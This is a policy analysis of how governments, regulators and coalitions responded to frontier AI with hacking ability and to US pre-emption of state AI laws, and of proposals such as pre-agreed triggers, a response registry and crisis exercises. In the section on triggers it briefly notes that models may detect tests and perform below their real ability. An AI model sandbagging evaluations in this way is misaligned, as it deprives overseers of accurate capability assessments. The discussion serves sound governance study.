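Bailey's letter of 28 August was the FSB's strongest statement. In it, he called on governments to support the safe release of frontier models "as a priority" and told financial firms and their suppliers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms" (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*). Many banks rely on the same few technology companies, and Bailey worried that one successful attack on a shared supplier could hit all of them at once. He wrote that the risks "will not respect national borders" (Roland, 2026, *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability*).

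But only the ministers who received the letter could act on it. The FSB was still "looking at what steps it can take", according to its press release of 31 August. In his next letter, on 12 October, Bailey introduced the final practices and said the safe adoption of AI would stay on the agenda for 2027, according to *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026).

By the November plenary in Basel, FSB members were also concerned that companies were borrowing heavily to invest in AI and might struggle to repay if profits fell short, according to 日本時事新聞's *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念 2027年はAI・ステーブルコインを優先* (2026), a Japanese-language report. The FSB's 2027 priority on AI could therefore involve much more work on debt than on hacking.

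### The American export controls of June

A single government, the United States, imposed the only clearly binding measure in the table. On 12 June (the date in Conner's analysis for Lawfare), the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, a more constrained version of the same model. The order applied both inside the United States and abroad, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for all customers, including Americans.

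The government cited national security. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick decided that safeguards were good enough for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, subject to negotiated conditions, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Most customers had been without the models for at least 19 days.

The order didn't affect Mythos Preview, so the defenders in Project Glasswing could keep using it, which limited the damage to security work. The order therefore wasn't strictly a response to Mythos Preview. Kutler and Weldon nevertheless see the order and the administration's response to the model as part of the same change, because the administration had previously preferred not to intervene.

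The order showed users abroad that a decision in Washington could, almost overnight, take away a tool they relied on. It also risked shutting out allied institutes just when American officials considered the models most dangerous. It was the kind of purely national approach that Bailey had argued against two weeks earlier.

The government acted very quickly once it had decided to, because officials used powers they already had and dealt with one company. But the order was crude, because nationality is a poor guide to who will misuse a model. It also led Anthropic to disconnect its American customers, which went further than the order's stated purpose required. The public doesn't know whether the order prevented any attacks, so it is hard to say whether 19 days without the models was justified.

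### Applying the timing model

The four stages of a response (noticing, telling, deciding and acting) went at very different speeds.

By the time the model was announced on 7 April, Anthropic and many of its partners had been using it for several weeks, and the company was already discussing it with American officials. Other governments apparently first learned about it from the announcement. AISI's results gave them independent evidence by day 6, which is about as fast as a serious evaluation can be done.

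The general warning also spread quickly, reaching the heads of the largest American banks by day 5 and the FSB's members by day 8. Details of individual flaws had to be shared more slowly, because publishing them before a fix was ready would have helped attackers. Anthropic told the software's maintainers privately and, for many of the flaws, published a cryptographic hash, which is a short code computed from a document. The hash doesn't reveal the document's contents, but it lets Anthropic prove later that it had written the document by the date the hash was published.

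The international response stalled at the decision stage. On day 146 the FSB was still considering what it could do. Bailey had explained the difficulty in April, saying that regulators who act too early may miss the target and distort the technology, while those who wait too long may lose control. This is the Collingridge dilemma, which was a good reason to hesitate in April but a weaker one by August, when officials had AISI's test results and months of experience with the model.

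Companies took most of the action. Anthropic's restriction took effect the day it was announced. Microsoft, Oracle and Palo Alto Networks issued many more fixes than usual because of the flaws the model had found. There were then too few people to install the fixes. Allison Sagraves, a former chief data officer of M&T Bank, told Kutler and Weldon that most institutions had no way to handle so many flaws and no one clearly responsible for how quickly they were fixed.

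How late the governments were depends on when the response window closed. If GLM-5.3 closed it, as Anthropic believes, governments had until some time in August (days 116 to 146). A more generous estimate is 4 November, day 211, when Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI found that model comparable at hacking to Mythos 5, which is presumably at least as capable as Mythos Preview. The FSB's final sound practices, on day 191, would have met only the later deadline. Even that would not have meant much, because the practices are voluntary and the FSB didn't write them for this danger.

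### Network, luck or one company's restraint

Supporters of loose coordination could cite the response in April. Within two weeks, authorities in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and the euro area were all paying attention to Claude Mythos Preview without being ordered to. The Next Web called the response "unusually coordinated for a technology event". It helped that financial regulators already had a body for sharing information about common risks, including a committee that watched for new ones. AI institutes have had much less time to build anything similar.

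Lucky timing also helped spread the news, probably saving days or a few weeks. The American bank chiefs happened to be in Washington when Bessent and Powell wanted to meet them, and the IMF meetings began the following week. If Anthropic had made its announcement in early May, the FSB's next plenary would still have been about a month away, but Bessent or Bailey could have arranged a video call. Timing can't explain why so little followed, because officials met again in June, August, October and November but never agreed on a joint measure for frontier models.

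Governments had time to hold those meetings mainly because Anthropic held the model back. If the company had released it to everyone on 7 April, AISI's test would have come out six days after attackers got access. The EU couldn't yet have enforced its rules on general-purpose models, because those powers began on 2 August. The US government probably could have stopped a release, as it showed in June, but there is no sign that it was preparing to do so in April. Its relations with Anthropic were also strained, because the Defense Department had labelled the company a supply chain risk and the two were fighting over this in court.

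OpenAI made a similar choice the same month and limited GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model tuned for security work, to vetted organisations. It is encouraging that two leading companies were willing to hold back a product, but both could have decided otherwise.

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August. By then, financial regulators had been discussing this kind of ability for four months and had repeatedly warned each other about it. The Financial Stability Board also had a Chinese member it could talk to. None of this stopped or visibly delayed the release.

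## How scattered groups respond to proposed laws

The text of a proposed law can change overnight, and a vote can follow within two days. Think tanks, campaign groups, state officials and companies all try to influence such proposals, usually with nobody in charge. Their longest contest over AI so far concerns federal pre-emption in the United States, which means using federal law to override state laws. Since May 2025, opponents have kept Congress from doing this to state AI laws, though they came within about a day of losing.

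### Finding out and agreeing on a reply

Groups often learn of a proposal from a leak. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, obtained a draft federal AI bill in June 2026 before its official release, as Mitchell reported in *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* (2026). It was a "discussion draft", which lawmakers circulate for comments before they introduce a bill. They introduced the bill 49 days later.

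Groups sometimes have almost no time to comment on a proposed law. The House Energy and Commerce Committee gave opponents one full working day to respond to its plan to freeze state AI laws. It published the plan on Sunday 11 May 2025 and scheduled the debate for 2 p.m. on Tuesday, according to IAPP's *House Commerce Committee floats 10-year moratorium on state-level AI enforcement*.

Groups that need to agree on a position quickly usually do it through a joint letter. A few organisations write it and send it round, and others sign or decline. Signatories only have to agree on a page or two about what is wrong with the proposal, not on what the law should be. *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*, an announcement from the Transparency Coalition, describes how that group and several others, including Encode and Common Sense Media, organised a letter from state lawmakers against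 the freeze. The 260 signatories were 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), another of the organisers. The organisers probably worked to get an even split between the parties.

Companies can start earlier because they can lobby for a bill before its text exists. Meta told the White House in April 2025 that state rules would raise its costs, according to Insurance Journal's *State AI Regulation Ban Tucked Into Republican Tax, Fiscal Bill* (2025). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, had proposed a moratorium the year before.

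### The 2025 moratorium

The committee's text would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing any law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It was part of President Trump's tax and spending bill, which the Senate could pass by a simple majority. NCSL (2025), the association of state legislatures, counted about 550 AI bills in at least 45 states and Puerto Rico that session.

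| Date in 2025 | Day | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 11 May | 0 | The House committee publishes the text |
| 14 May | 3 | The committee passes it; NCSL announces its letter of opposition |
| 16 May | 5 | About 40 state attorneys general write to Congress |
| 22 May | 11 | The House passes the bill, including the moratorium |
| 5 June | 25 | A Senate committee publishes its own version |
| 29 June | 49 | Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz agree a compromise |
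| 30 June | 50 | Blackburn abandons it |
| 1 July | 51 | The Senate votes 99–1 to remove the moratorium |

Opponents failed to stop the moratorium in the House. The attorneys general and a group of civil-rights and consumer organisations wrote after the committee had voted, and the organisations' letter, National Consumer Law Center's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), mentions the committee's decision. Consumer groups won an exemption for state laws with criminal penalties. But an attempt to strike the whole moratorium failed in the Rules Committee, as IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate* recounts.

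Opponents of the state AI moratorium had almost six more weeks to respond while the bill was in the Senate. The Senate's version tied the moratorium to $500 million of new broadband funding, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. This helped the opponents because some Republican senators disliked putting popular internet grants at risk, as Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reports. Others thought their own states had good AI laws. By the end, 17 Republican governors opposed the moratorium, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now*.

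Conservatives who distrusted big technology companies were probably essential to defeating the moratorium. Broadband Breakfast's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025), an Associated Press story, reports that the activist Mike Davis urged viewers of Steve Bannon's show to call their senators. Davis also said he had texted Trump, advising him to stay neutral. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, opposed the moratorium too. Cruz, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, supported it. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) reports that the measure was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta.

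The moratorium nearly survived anyway. On Sunday 29 June, Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican and one of its leading critics, agreed with Cruz to shorten it to five years and exempt laws on child safety and on the use of people's likenesses. *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, an account written that week for the newsletter Transformer, reports that LawAI, a legal research group, published an analysis the same night showing that the exemptions might not work as Blackburn intended. Campaign groups took the analysis to Senate leaders on Monday, while Davis and Bannon reportedly called Blackburn's office. Late that day, Blackburn backed out of the deal and joined Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing to remove the moratorium.

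A central body could not easily have done this faster. LawAI had lawyers, the campaign groups had contacts in the Senate, and Bannon had an audience. Each acted without waiting for permission.

The victory was less secure than the final vote suggests. Cruz supported removing the moratorium only after he saw that it was going to lose. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *Victory! Dangerous A.I. Moratorium Struck Down* called the result a "narrow escape".

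Transformer credits AI safety groups with much of the work but doubts that they showed much power of their own. Blackburn had been willing to accept a moratorium that exempted laws protecting children and artists, and many of the groups involved cared mainly about those subjects. Transformer guesses that a moratorium that blocked only laws on extreme risks would have passed, which is discouraging for anyone worried about dangerous capabilities. Nobody can test this guess, but it fits Blackburn's behavior.

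### Pre-emption since the vote

Supporters of a ban on state AI laws soon tried again. On 17 November 2025, news broke that House Republican leaders were considering putting the ban in the annual defence bill, according to Alvarez's *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (2025), which the Center for American Progress published two days after the news. On 25 November, 36 state attorneys general wrote to congressional leaders to oppose the ban (National Association of Attorneys General, *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*, 2025). Trump openly backed the effort this time, but Congress again passed no ban.

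The administration then acted without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, it told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national standard. It also pressured Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026).

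In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a draft statement that would treat some state laws, such as Colorado's, as pre-empted where they conflict with federal rules. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied within the month that the agency had no such power. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists these actions and notes that none was a statute.

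Pressure can weaken state AI laws even without a federal pre-emption statute, though. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and opponents of pre-emption protected the state's right to have a strong law. But Elon Musk's xAI and the US Justice Department both sued over it, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a weaker law based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC objected that the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements.

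On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the discussion draft that had leaked. It would have set federal rules and overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Two state senators worked with ARI to organise a letter against it, which 203 state legislators signed within two weeks (Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy*).

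The FRONTIER Act, a bill that followed on 23 July, looks narrower. It would create federal duties on transparency, independent audits and incident reporting for the largest developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). States could not add obligations for developers in those areas, but they could still protect minors and regulate businesses that use AI.

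Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, as Chow reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026). On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which the federal rules would be a minimum and states could keep stricter ones. Somebody would still have to decide which state laws count as stricter. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI laws.

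### The European response to the Digital Omnibus

European campaigners were at least as quick as the Americans but achieved much less. Drafts of the Digital Omnibus, which postponed much of the EU AI Act, leaked in early November 2025. On 13 November, more than 120 civil society organisations and trade unions published a joint statement against weakening the EU's digital rules, six days before the Commission released its proposal.

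The final law still delayed most duties for high-risk systems. Parliament did add the ban on nudification apps, but probably more because of the outrage over Grok than because of any letter.

Business had asked for a delay much earlier. In early July 2025, the heads of large European companies, including ASML and Airbus, sent the Commission a letter urging it to pause the AI Act for two years. A Commission spokesperson answered, "There is no pause," but the Commission proposed one in November. The letter may not have caused the change, since the technical standards were late and some governments also wanted more time.

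Opponents of the Omnibus needed Parliament only to do nothing for the AI Act's duties to start on time, an advantage that usually helps to block a law. They lost because a large majority of Parliament wanted the package. In the US Senate, by contrast, the outcome depended on a few Republicans who already had doubts, and Blackburn's change of mind was enough to end the deal.

### Blocking and building

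A common explanation for the American result is that loose coalitions can block laws faster than they can write them. Bannon's supporters, child-safety campaigners and AI safety researchers could all oppose the moratorium for different reasons. To write a federal law together, they would have to agree on which risks matter, who enforces the rules and what the penalties are.

The 2026 bill showed some of these differences. LawAI, whose analysis had helped to stop the 2025 compromise, said that the June text should not pass as written, but that a similar one with narrower pre-emption and stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step". The 203 state legislators warned against overriding state laws without first creating comprehensive federal protections, so a sponsor could satisfy LawAI and still face their opposition.

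But the supporters of pre-emption also failed to get a statute through Congress in 19 months, even though they were better organised. They had a single demand and the backing of the White House and several of the largest technology companies. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, so a minority can usually stop them. Blocking a bill therefore seems easier than passing one in large part because of how Congress works, and that would still be true if the coalitions had a leader.

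Election spending hasn't settled the dispute over AI regulation. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, put $79 million into 68 congressional races. Leading the Future, which wants a single set of national rules, started with about $100 million. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

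Their biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In November, most of the Republicans backed by either side lost. The spending may still influence lawmakers who want to avoid similar attacks, an effect that can't be measured from election results.

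Loose coalitions have also helped to pass laws. Encode was one of the sponsors of SB 53, California's law on frontier models. Its predecessor, SB 1047, was introduced in February 2024, and the governor vetoed it that September. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, 23 months after SB 1047 was introduced, whereas defeating the moratorium took 51 days. The EU's AI Act, which a single institution drafted, took longer than the California effort, but the California coalition had a sympathetic legislature and needed to persuade only one state.

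The 99–1 vote makes blocking look more reliable than it is. Opponents have to defeat a proposal every time it comes up, because it becomes law if it passes once. If they had an independent 90% chance of stopping each attempt, their chance of stopping five in a row would be 59%. Each success also only preserves the existing law. The groups that saved the states' right to regulate AI in 2025 did not gain any rules for dangerous models by doing so.

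### Signs of poor coordination

Duplicated submissions are easy to spot but not always a problem. In 2025 state legislators, attorneys general and governors all sent Congress much the same message, which probably helped because senators could see how many of their own allies objected. In a technical consultation, though, fifty copies of one paragraph add little. A clause that nobody has examined is more worrying than duplication. On the last weekend of June 2025, LawAI's reading of the exemptions was more useful than another letter would have been, because Blackburn learned something new from it.

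Contradictory requests do more damage, because a lawmaker who hears "amend it" from one ally and "kill it" from another can pick whichever is more convenient. The allies sincerely disagreed about the 2026 bill, and coordination could not have changed that. But allies can still tell each other, before issuing press releases, which changes would make them drop their opposition, and failing to do so is poor coordination.

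Missed deadlines are the clearest sign that a group responded too slowly, and comparing the date on each letter with the date of the next vote reveals them. The campaign against the moratorium produced its first letters within days but was still too late for the House committee. It was in time for the Senate largely because the bill had further stages to go through.

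## Agreeing in advance what each body will do

After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the warning reached financial authorities in several countries within days, but they then spent months considering how to respond. Governments could do part of that work before the next such model appears by deciding now what each will do if a certain thing happens. Such plans depend on triggers, which are conditions agreed in advance that set off a stated action when they are met.

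In the earlier invented example, a response window of 17 weeks left the institute only two weeks to check its findings. If the foreign government had already chosen its restriction and needed one week instead of six to confirm that the case fitted, the institute would have had seven weeks.

Each body keeps its authority, because it writes its own plan under its own law and can change it later. Banking already works partly this way. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the think tank Chatham House, describes how regulators score the world's most important banks. A bank whose score passes a threshold automatically faces closer supervision, extra planning duties and higher capital requirements. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) publishes the list, and national authorities apply the rules. An AI version would be harder to run,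 because a model's abilities have to be discovered, while a bank's size is recorded in its accounts.

The same paper describes the WannaCry attack of May 2017. The ransomware, which locked people out of their files, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Some British hospital trusts shut down their systems as a precaution because they had not received central advice early enough.

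### The Scenario Response Registry

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already have triggers of their own. Each has promised to add safeguards or hold back a model if tests show that its abilities have passed a certain level. But these rules mostly concern what happens inside the company. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points out that in a crisis, companies, regulators and infrastructure operators would either be discussing their responses for the first time or acting without knowing how the others reason. He proposes a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority, which would work as follows:

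1. An independent technical panel with rotating membership writes a library of scenarios, each with the harm it could cause.
2. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies file "if-then" plans. Each plan gives the threshold for acting, the action, and the money or staff set aside for it.
3. The authority puts the plans in a standard format with a date on each, so that nobody can quietly rewrite one afterwards.
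4. Its staff compare the plans, look for gaps and overlaps, and suggest improvements.
5. Drills and real incidents show which scenarios need changing, and the panel updates the library.

The scenarios could be widely available, but only the authority and the bodies concerned would see the plans and the comparison. A public list of what every bank and laboratory will do in an attack, and how long that will take, would be very useful to an attacker.

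Mengesha suggests rewards for good plans, including lighter regulatory treatment, access to publicly funded computing and eligibility for government contracts. Companies would also put up a bond or take out a form of insurance, which they would forfeit if their trigger was met and they failed to act. Regulators would update each company's score and use it to decide how closely to audit the company and how much capital it must hold.

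He thinks openness about plans could improve coordination a good deal, even without legal commitments. A first version would need only a set of scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises, so one country, two allies or one industry could start it.

Mengesha bases part of his argument on experiments about climate change, in which people had to contribute to a common fund to avert a catastrophe. When they didn't know where the danger threshold was, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted to cooperate. Mengesha explains this by their doubts about what others would do. A registry would reduce those doubts, but nobody could learn from it at what level of ability a model becomes dangerous, so it might help less than the comparison suggests.

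### A sample entry

The entry below is illustrative, and its numbers are invented unless otherwise noted. In the scenario, a company's closed model turns out to be able to break into a small business network by itself, and open-weight models will probably match it in about four months. The trigger is that the model completes a simulated 32-step attack at least once in ten attempts.

| Who files the plan | If | Then | Time allowed | Set aside in advance |
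|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own test meets the trigger | Limit the model to approved defenders and give the national institute a version without safeguards | 1 day | Free use for 50 organisations |
| National AI institute | The developer hands over the model | Repeat the test and send the result to regulators and foreign institutes | 14 days | Four testers on call |
| Financial regulator | The institute confirms the result | Tell banks to search their own software for flaws | 3 days | A contact at every large bank |
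| Large bank | The regulator's notice arrives | Search its payment systems with the restricted model and fix the worst flaws | 30 days | Ten engineers |

If everyone used all the time allowed, the bank would finish 48 days after the developer's test, well within four months. But the bank is counting on access to the restricted model, while the developer might give all 50 places to software makers. Registry staff could spot this mismatch by reading the two plans side by side. European banks discovered the same problem in April 2026, after the model existed. Nobody has filed a plan for the day an open-weight model catches up.

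The number of successes required to trigger action affects how often the test misses a capable model. A model that succeeds 30% of the time, the rate AISI measured for Claude Mythos Preview, has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, but only a 62% chance of at least three. Requiring only one success produces more false alarms, since a model that succeeds just 5% of the time would trigger action in 40% of tests. That seems acceptable because the first actions are mild and easy to reverse.

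A vague trigger, such as "severe cyber risk", would save little time because officials would have to argue about its meaning during the emergency. But a precise one can go out of date quickly. Within months of Mythos Preview's first success, AISI needed harder simulations to tell the best models apart. Models may also detect tests and perform below their real ability on them. A sensible plan would set a measured trigger, allow named officials to declare the condition met on other evidence, and schedule a review of both a few months away.

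### Why companies might not file, or might not act

Companies have good commercial reasons to stay vague. Mengesha argues that ambiguity preserves their bargaining power with regulators and competitors, while a written trigger exposes their trade-offs and limits what managers can do later. A company that delays a product also bears most of the cost, though everyone shares the benefit. Rewards might persuade some companies to file anyway, but a company could collect them by setting a trigger so high that it would never be met. The Seoul commitments of 2024 have the same weakness. The panel would have to judge the triggers as well as the quality of the plans.

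A company may ignore even a well-written plan, so the bond has to be large enough to prevent this. Suppose that holding back a model for a month would cost a company $100 million, and that there was a 50% chance of anyone proving the trigger was met. A company that cared only about money would keep its promise only if the bond exceeded $200 million. Small companies couldn't afford that, and large ones would lobby against it. Regular drills are cheaper and would at least reveal plans that companies lack the staff to carry out.

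Some plans could make matters worse. Mengesha mentions that Anthropic has kept the option to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes the same threshold without them. If several companies filed plans with this rule, one company's lapse could lead the others to lower their safeguards too. A registry wouldn't prevent this, but regulators would know about the risk beforehand.

The real event may also match none of the scenarios. Mengesha warns that the library could be too narrow, or so broad that nobody can prepare properly, and that companies or officials could distort it to suit their interests. He recommends Robust Decision Making, in which analysts test a plan against hundreds of possible futures and keep the actions that work in most of them. For a registry, this would mean prioritizing actions that are useful whatever the cause, such as reaching the right person at every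 large bank within an hour. Improvisation will still matter. An independent researcher stopped WannaCry from spreading on its first evening by buying a domain name, which was probably in nobody's plan.

### Ready-made agreements

A registry coordinates separate decisions, but some measures work only if several governments adopt them. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting treaties or smaller agreements for these measures before a crisis and keeping them ready.

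Their precedent is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons. The United States had led the writing of a complete draft years before enough governments supported it. Once enough did, the parties could adopt it relatively quickly.

But governments took almost three decades to agree on this same amendment, and the draft shortened only the last part of that delay. The amendment also changed a treaty that already had members, regular meetings and reporting rules, and it still didn't enter into force until January 2019, more than two years after its adoption. No AI treaty with worldwide membership exists to amend. The precedent is useful evidence that a draft can be kept until politicians are ready, but it offers little guidance on how to get a restriction into force within months.

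Wilkinson and colleagues set three conditions for a ready-made agreement:

- Governments must settle its core beforehand, including its scope, main duties and terms, how they will carry it out and, in general terms, how they will handle compliance.
- It must come in separate parts that they can combine and amend to suit the crisis.
- The bodies that carry it out must be ready to use existing means of enforcement.

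Informal talks alongside the official Kigali negotiations helped because countries could explore ideas without committing themselves. The paper suggests the UN's Global Dialogue as a place for similar talks on AI.

Governments can draft agreements more easily in quiet times partly because they can postpone the hardest questions, such as who enforces the agreement, who pays and how much sovereignty each state gives up. Wilkinson and colleagues count this as an advantage. But these questions are also the most likely to delay a decision in an emergency, so an agreement that leaves them all open may save only the time needed to write the easy clauses.

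Organisations can more easily prepare their own procedures, since these don't need a new treaty. The FSB already has arrangements for coordinating in financial crises, and the paper proposes extending them to shocks caused by AI. This looks like one of the more practical ideas, given how long the FSB spent considering its options after the Mythos announcement.

Companies are preparing too. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have been privately planning for the political reaction to an AI catastrophe, most likely a large cyberattack. They are concentrating on educating members of Congress, because they want to shape the laws politicians will turn to afterwards. OpenAI confirmed it holds preparedness exercises but said it doesn't treat the scenarios as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to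 comment. If companies have draft laws ready when a crisis comes and governments don't, legislators will probably start from the companies' drafts.

### Red lines, emergency powers and back-channels

Red lines are levels or kinds of AI risk that governments agree in advance to treat as unacceptable. In Chatham House's version, crossing one would trigger a procedure, such as reporting a threat when someone uses AI to design a biological weapon. This works only if the parties agree on who decides whether someone has crossed a line, and on what evidence. The United States and Russia both want to keep national control of AI, so each would probably insist on judging for itself. They might more easily accept a red line that only obliges them to consult each other.

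Emergency powers operate within one country. Chatham House recommends laws that let a government quickly demand data from companies, impose temporary restrictions on AI systems and open international channels for dealing with a crisis. The powers would take effect automatically when a defined trigger is met. They would also need judicial limits, outside scrutiny and strict transparency, so that governments can't use a crisis to escape democratic control.

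The American order of June 2026 shows why it helps to write such powers in advance. Officials used export controls, which treat people differently by nationality. A law written for dangerous models could have let them restrict access to approved security teams from any country.

Automatic activation saves the most time, but nobody checks whether the trigger went off by mistake. It suits demands for data and calls to other governments, which do little harm if the alarm is false. Restrictions on a widely used model can do real damage, so a named official should probably have to approve them, perhaps within a day or two.

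Chatham House would also give AI institutes a formal role in crisis response. Governments could have an institute confirm that a trigger has been met and have another agency issue the order, so that companies don't treat the institute as a regulator.

Back-channels are private lines between people who can make decisions, modeled on the hotline that Moscow and Washington set up after the Cuban missile crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues think open international talks are too slow for an emergency but can supply the common terms officials need when they use a private line. The channel on AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026 could become such a line. For that, both sides need to name people who are always reachable and have the authority to respond, and to test the line regularly. Otherwise, officials may discover during an incident that the person at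 the other end has to wait for instructions.

Technical experts need their own channels for sharing information. During the WannaCry attack, companies and Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre shared information fairly informally, and this worked well. Relying on formal arrangements alone is risky. When COVID-19 spread, governments had international health rules and an emergency committee, but Wilkinson and colleagues describe the global response as improvised, with national interests overriding a shared sense of threat.

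### Joint exercises

Exercises let officials test plans before they have to rely on them. US officials and industry held their first joint simulation of a cyberattack on an AI system in June 2024, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). Participants concluded that they would need a different playbook from the one for ordinary hacking.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the most relevant exercises for governments, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France. The research organisation RAND Europe developed them with Britain's AISI and the Canadian institute Mila. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were carrying out large-scale cyberattacks with FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer the government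 had publicly backed and funded. In the second round, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards.

Participants spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it, because they had no agreed thresholds for a national crisis. They had no independent way to judge the model's risks, so they depended on what the developer chose to tell them. Acting against the developer also meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company. They found international negotiations too slow to help during the crisis.

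The second round is a useful test for any if-then plan. In the first round, the government could put pressure on a developer it had funded. After the open-weight release, it lost that leverage, and officials had to think about protecting the targets instead. A plan that relied on contacting the developer before every action would have failed halfway through the exercise.

Other exercises also support agreeing on responses in advance. In a series run by RAND, participants played senior members of the US National Security Council. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of the participants' priorities was a detailed response plan written before the crisis. A British study used interviews with 25 experts and a simulated security incident to examine how AI could spread false information in a crisis. It recommended severity thresholds and formal arrangements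 for sharing data with AI companies, according to Think Digital Partners' *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (2026).

A NATO exercise on AI-enabled attacks tested coordination between countries more directly, with some participants in Poland and others joining from home. FDD (2026), an American think tank, reports that the teams did not coordinate as well as a real crisis would require. An observer remarked that ministries often "work beside each other but not with each other", and the teams struggled to synchronise their responses across time zones. A response plan that allows one day for a decision should therefore specify which time zone the deadline follows.

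France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, included many more companies in its exercise of 11 February 2025. ANSSI's *AI & Cyber* (2025) reports that more than 200 professionals of 20 nationalities and about 70 companies took part. They worked through two scenarios in which attackers compromised the AI supply chain, meaning the outside models, data and software that an AI system depends on. ANSSI held the exercise because AI specialists and cybersecurity specialists didn't cooperate enough. Participants found that organisations' existing crisis procedures still applied but needed adapting, and that suppliers and customers had to be clearer about who was responsible for what. They also wanted public security alerts that data scientists could understand and use. ANSSI has published the scenario and materials in English, so another government could repeat the exercise.

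Lawmakers have also started to practise. In July 2026, members of the US House of Representatives considered how to respond to simulated AI-enabled Chinese attacks on American infrastructure, according to *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

AI exercises are still small compared with those for ordinary cyberattacks. The three European sessions involved 45 to 60 officials in total. Cyber Europe 2026, a two-day exercise in June on attacks against railways and shipping, had more than 5,000 participants, according to Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises*. Adding a frontier model to the next Cyber Europe scenario would probably be cheaper than organizing a separate AI exercise of that size.

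Several of these exercises led people to ask for thresholds and written plans, but that isn't proof that they make responses faster. Organisers who care about preparedness wrote the scenarios, and participants rarely ask for less preparation after an exercise. A better test would give half the teams a plan with agreed triggers, then compare how quickly each half made decisions and how often those decisions were bad.

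### Fast advice and fewer checks

Routines for responding quickly can also make expert advice worse. Eijking (2026), in *Time frames*, studied policy documents from the World Health Organization (WHO) and the UN's World Food Programme, which both have such routines. He argues that these routines weaken the checks on overconfident experts.

WHO specialists gather reports from the media, disease surveillance systems and country offices, then condense them into a single risk level, from low to very high. Once the WHO has graded an event as an emergency, it can release up to $500,000 within 24 hours of an approved request. But the single rating leaves out dissenting assessments, and the WHO draws the experts from its existing network, so people who might disagree have less chance to object. The World Food Programme uses drones and machine learning to assess disaster damage in hours instead of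 weeks. This makes the programme more dependent on the companies that supply the technology and makes other kinds of knowledge harder to bring in.

Eijking says he isn't arguing for or against rapid response, and he didn't measure whether fast assessments are wrong more often. But his concerns apply well to AI. Few people can test a frontier model, many of them know each other, and they depend on companies for access. A trigger based on one standard test would reduce their judgement to a single yes or no, and with a registry, a dozen organisations could act on that answer at once.

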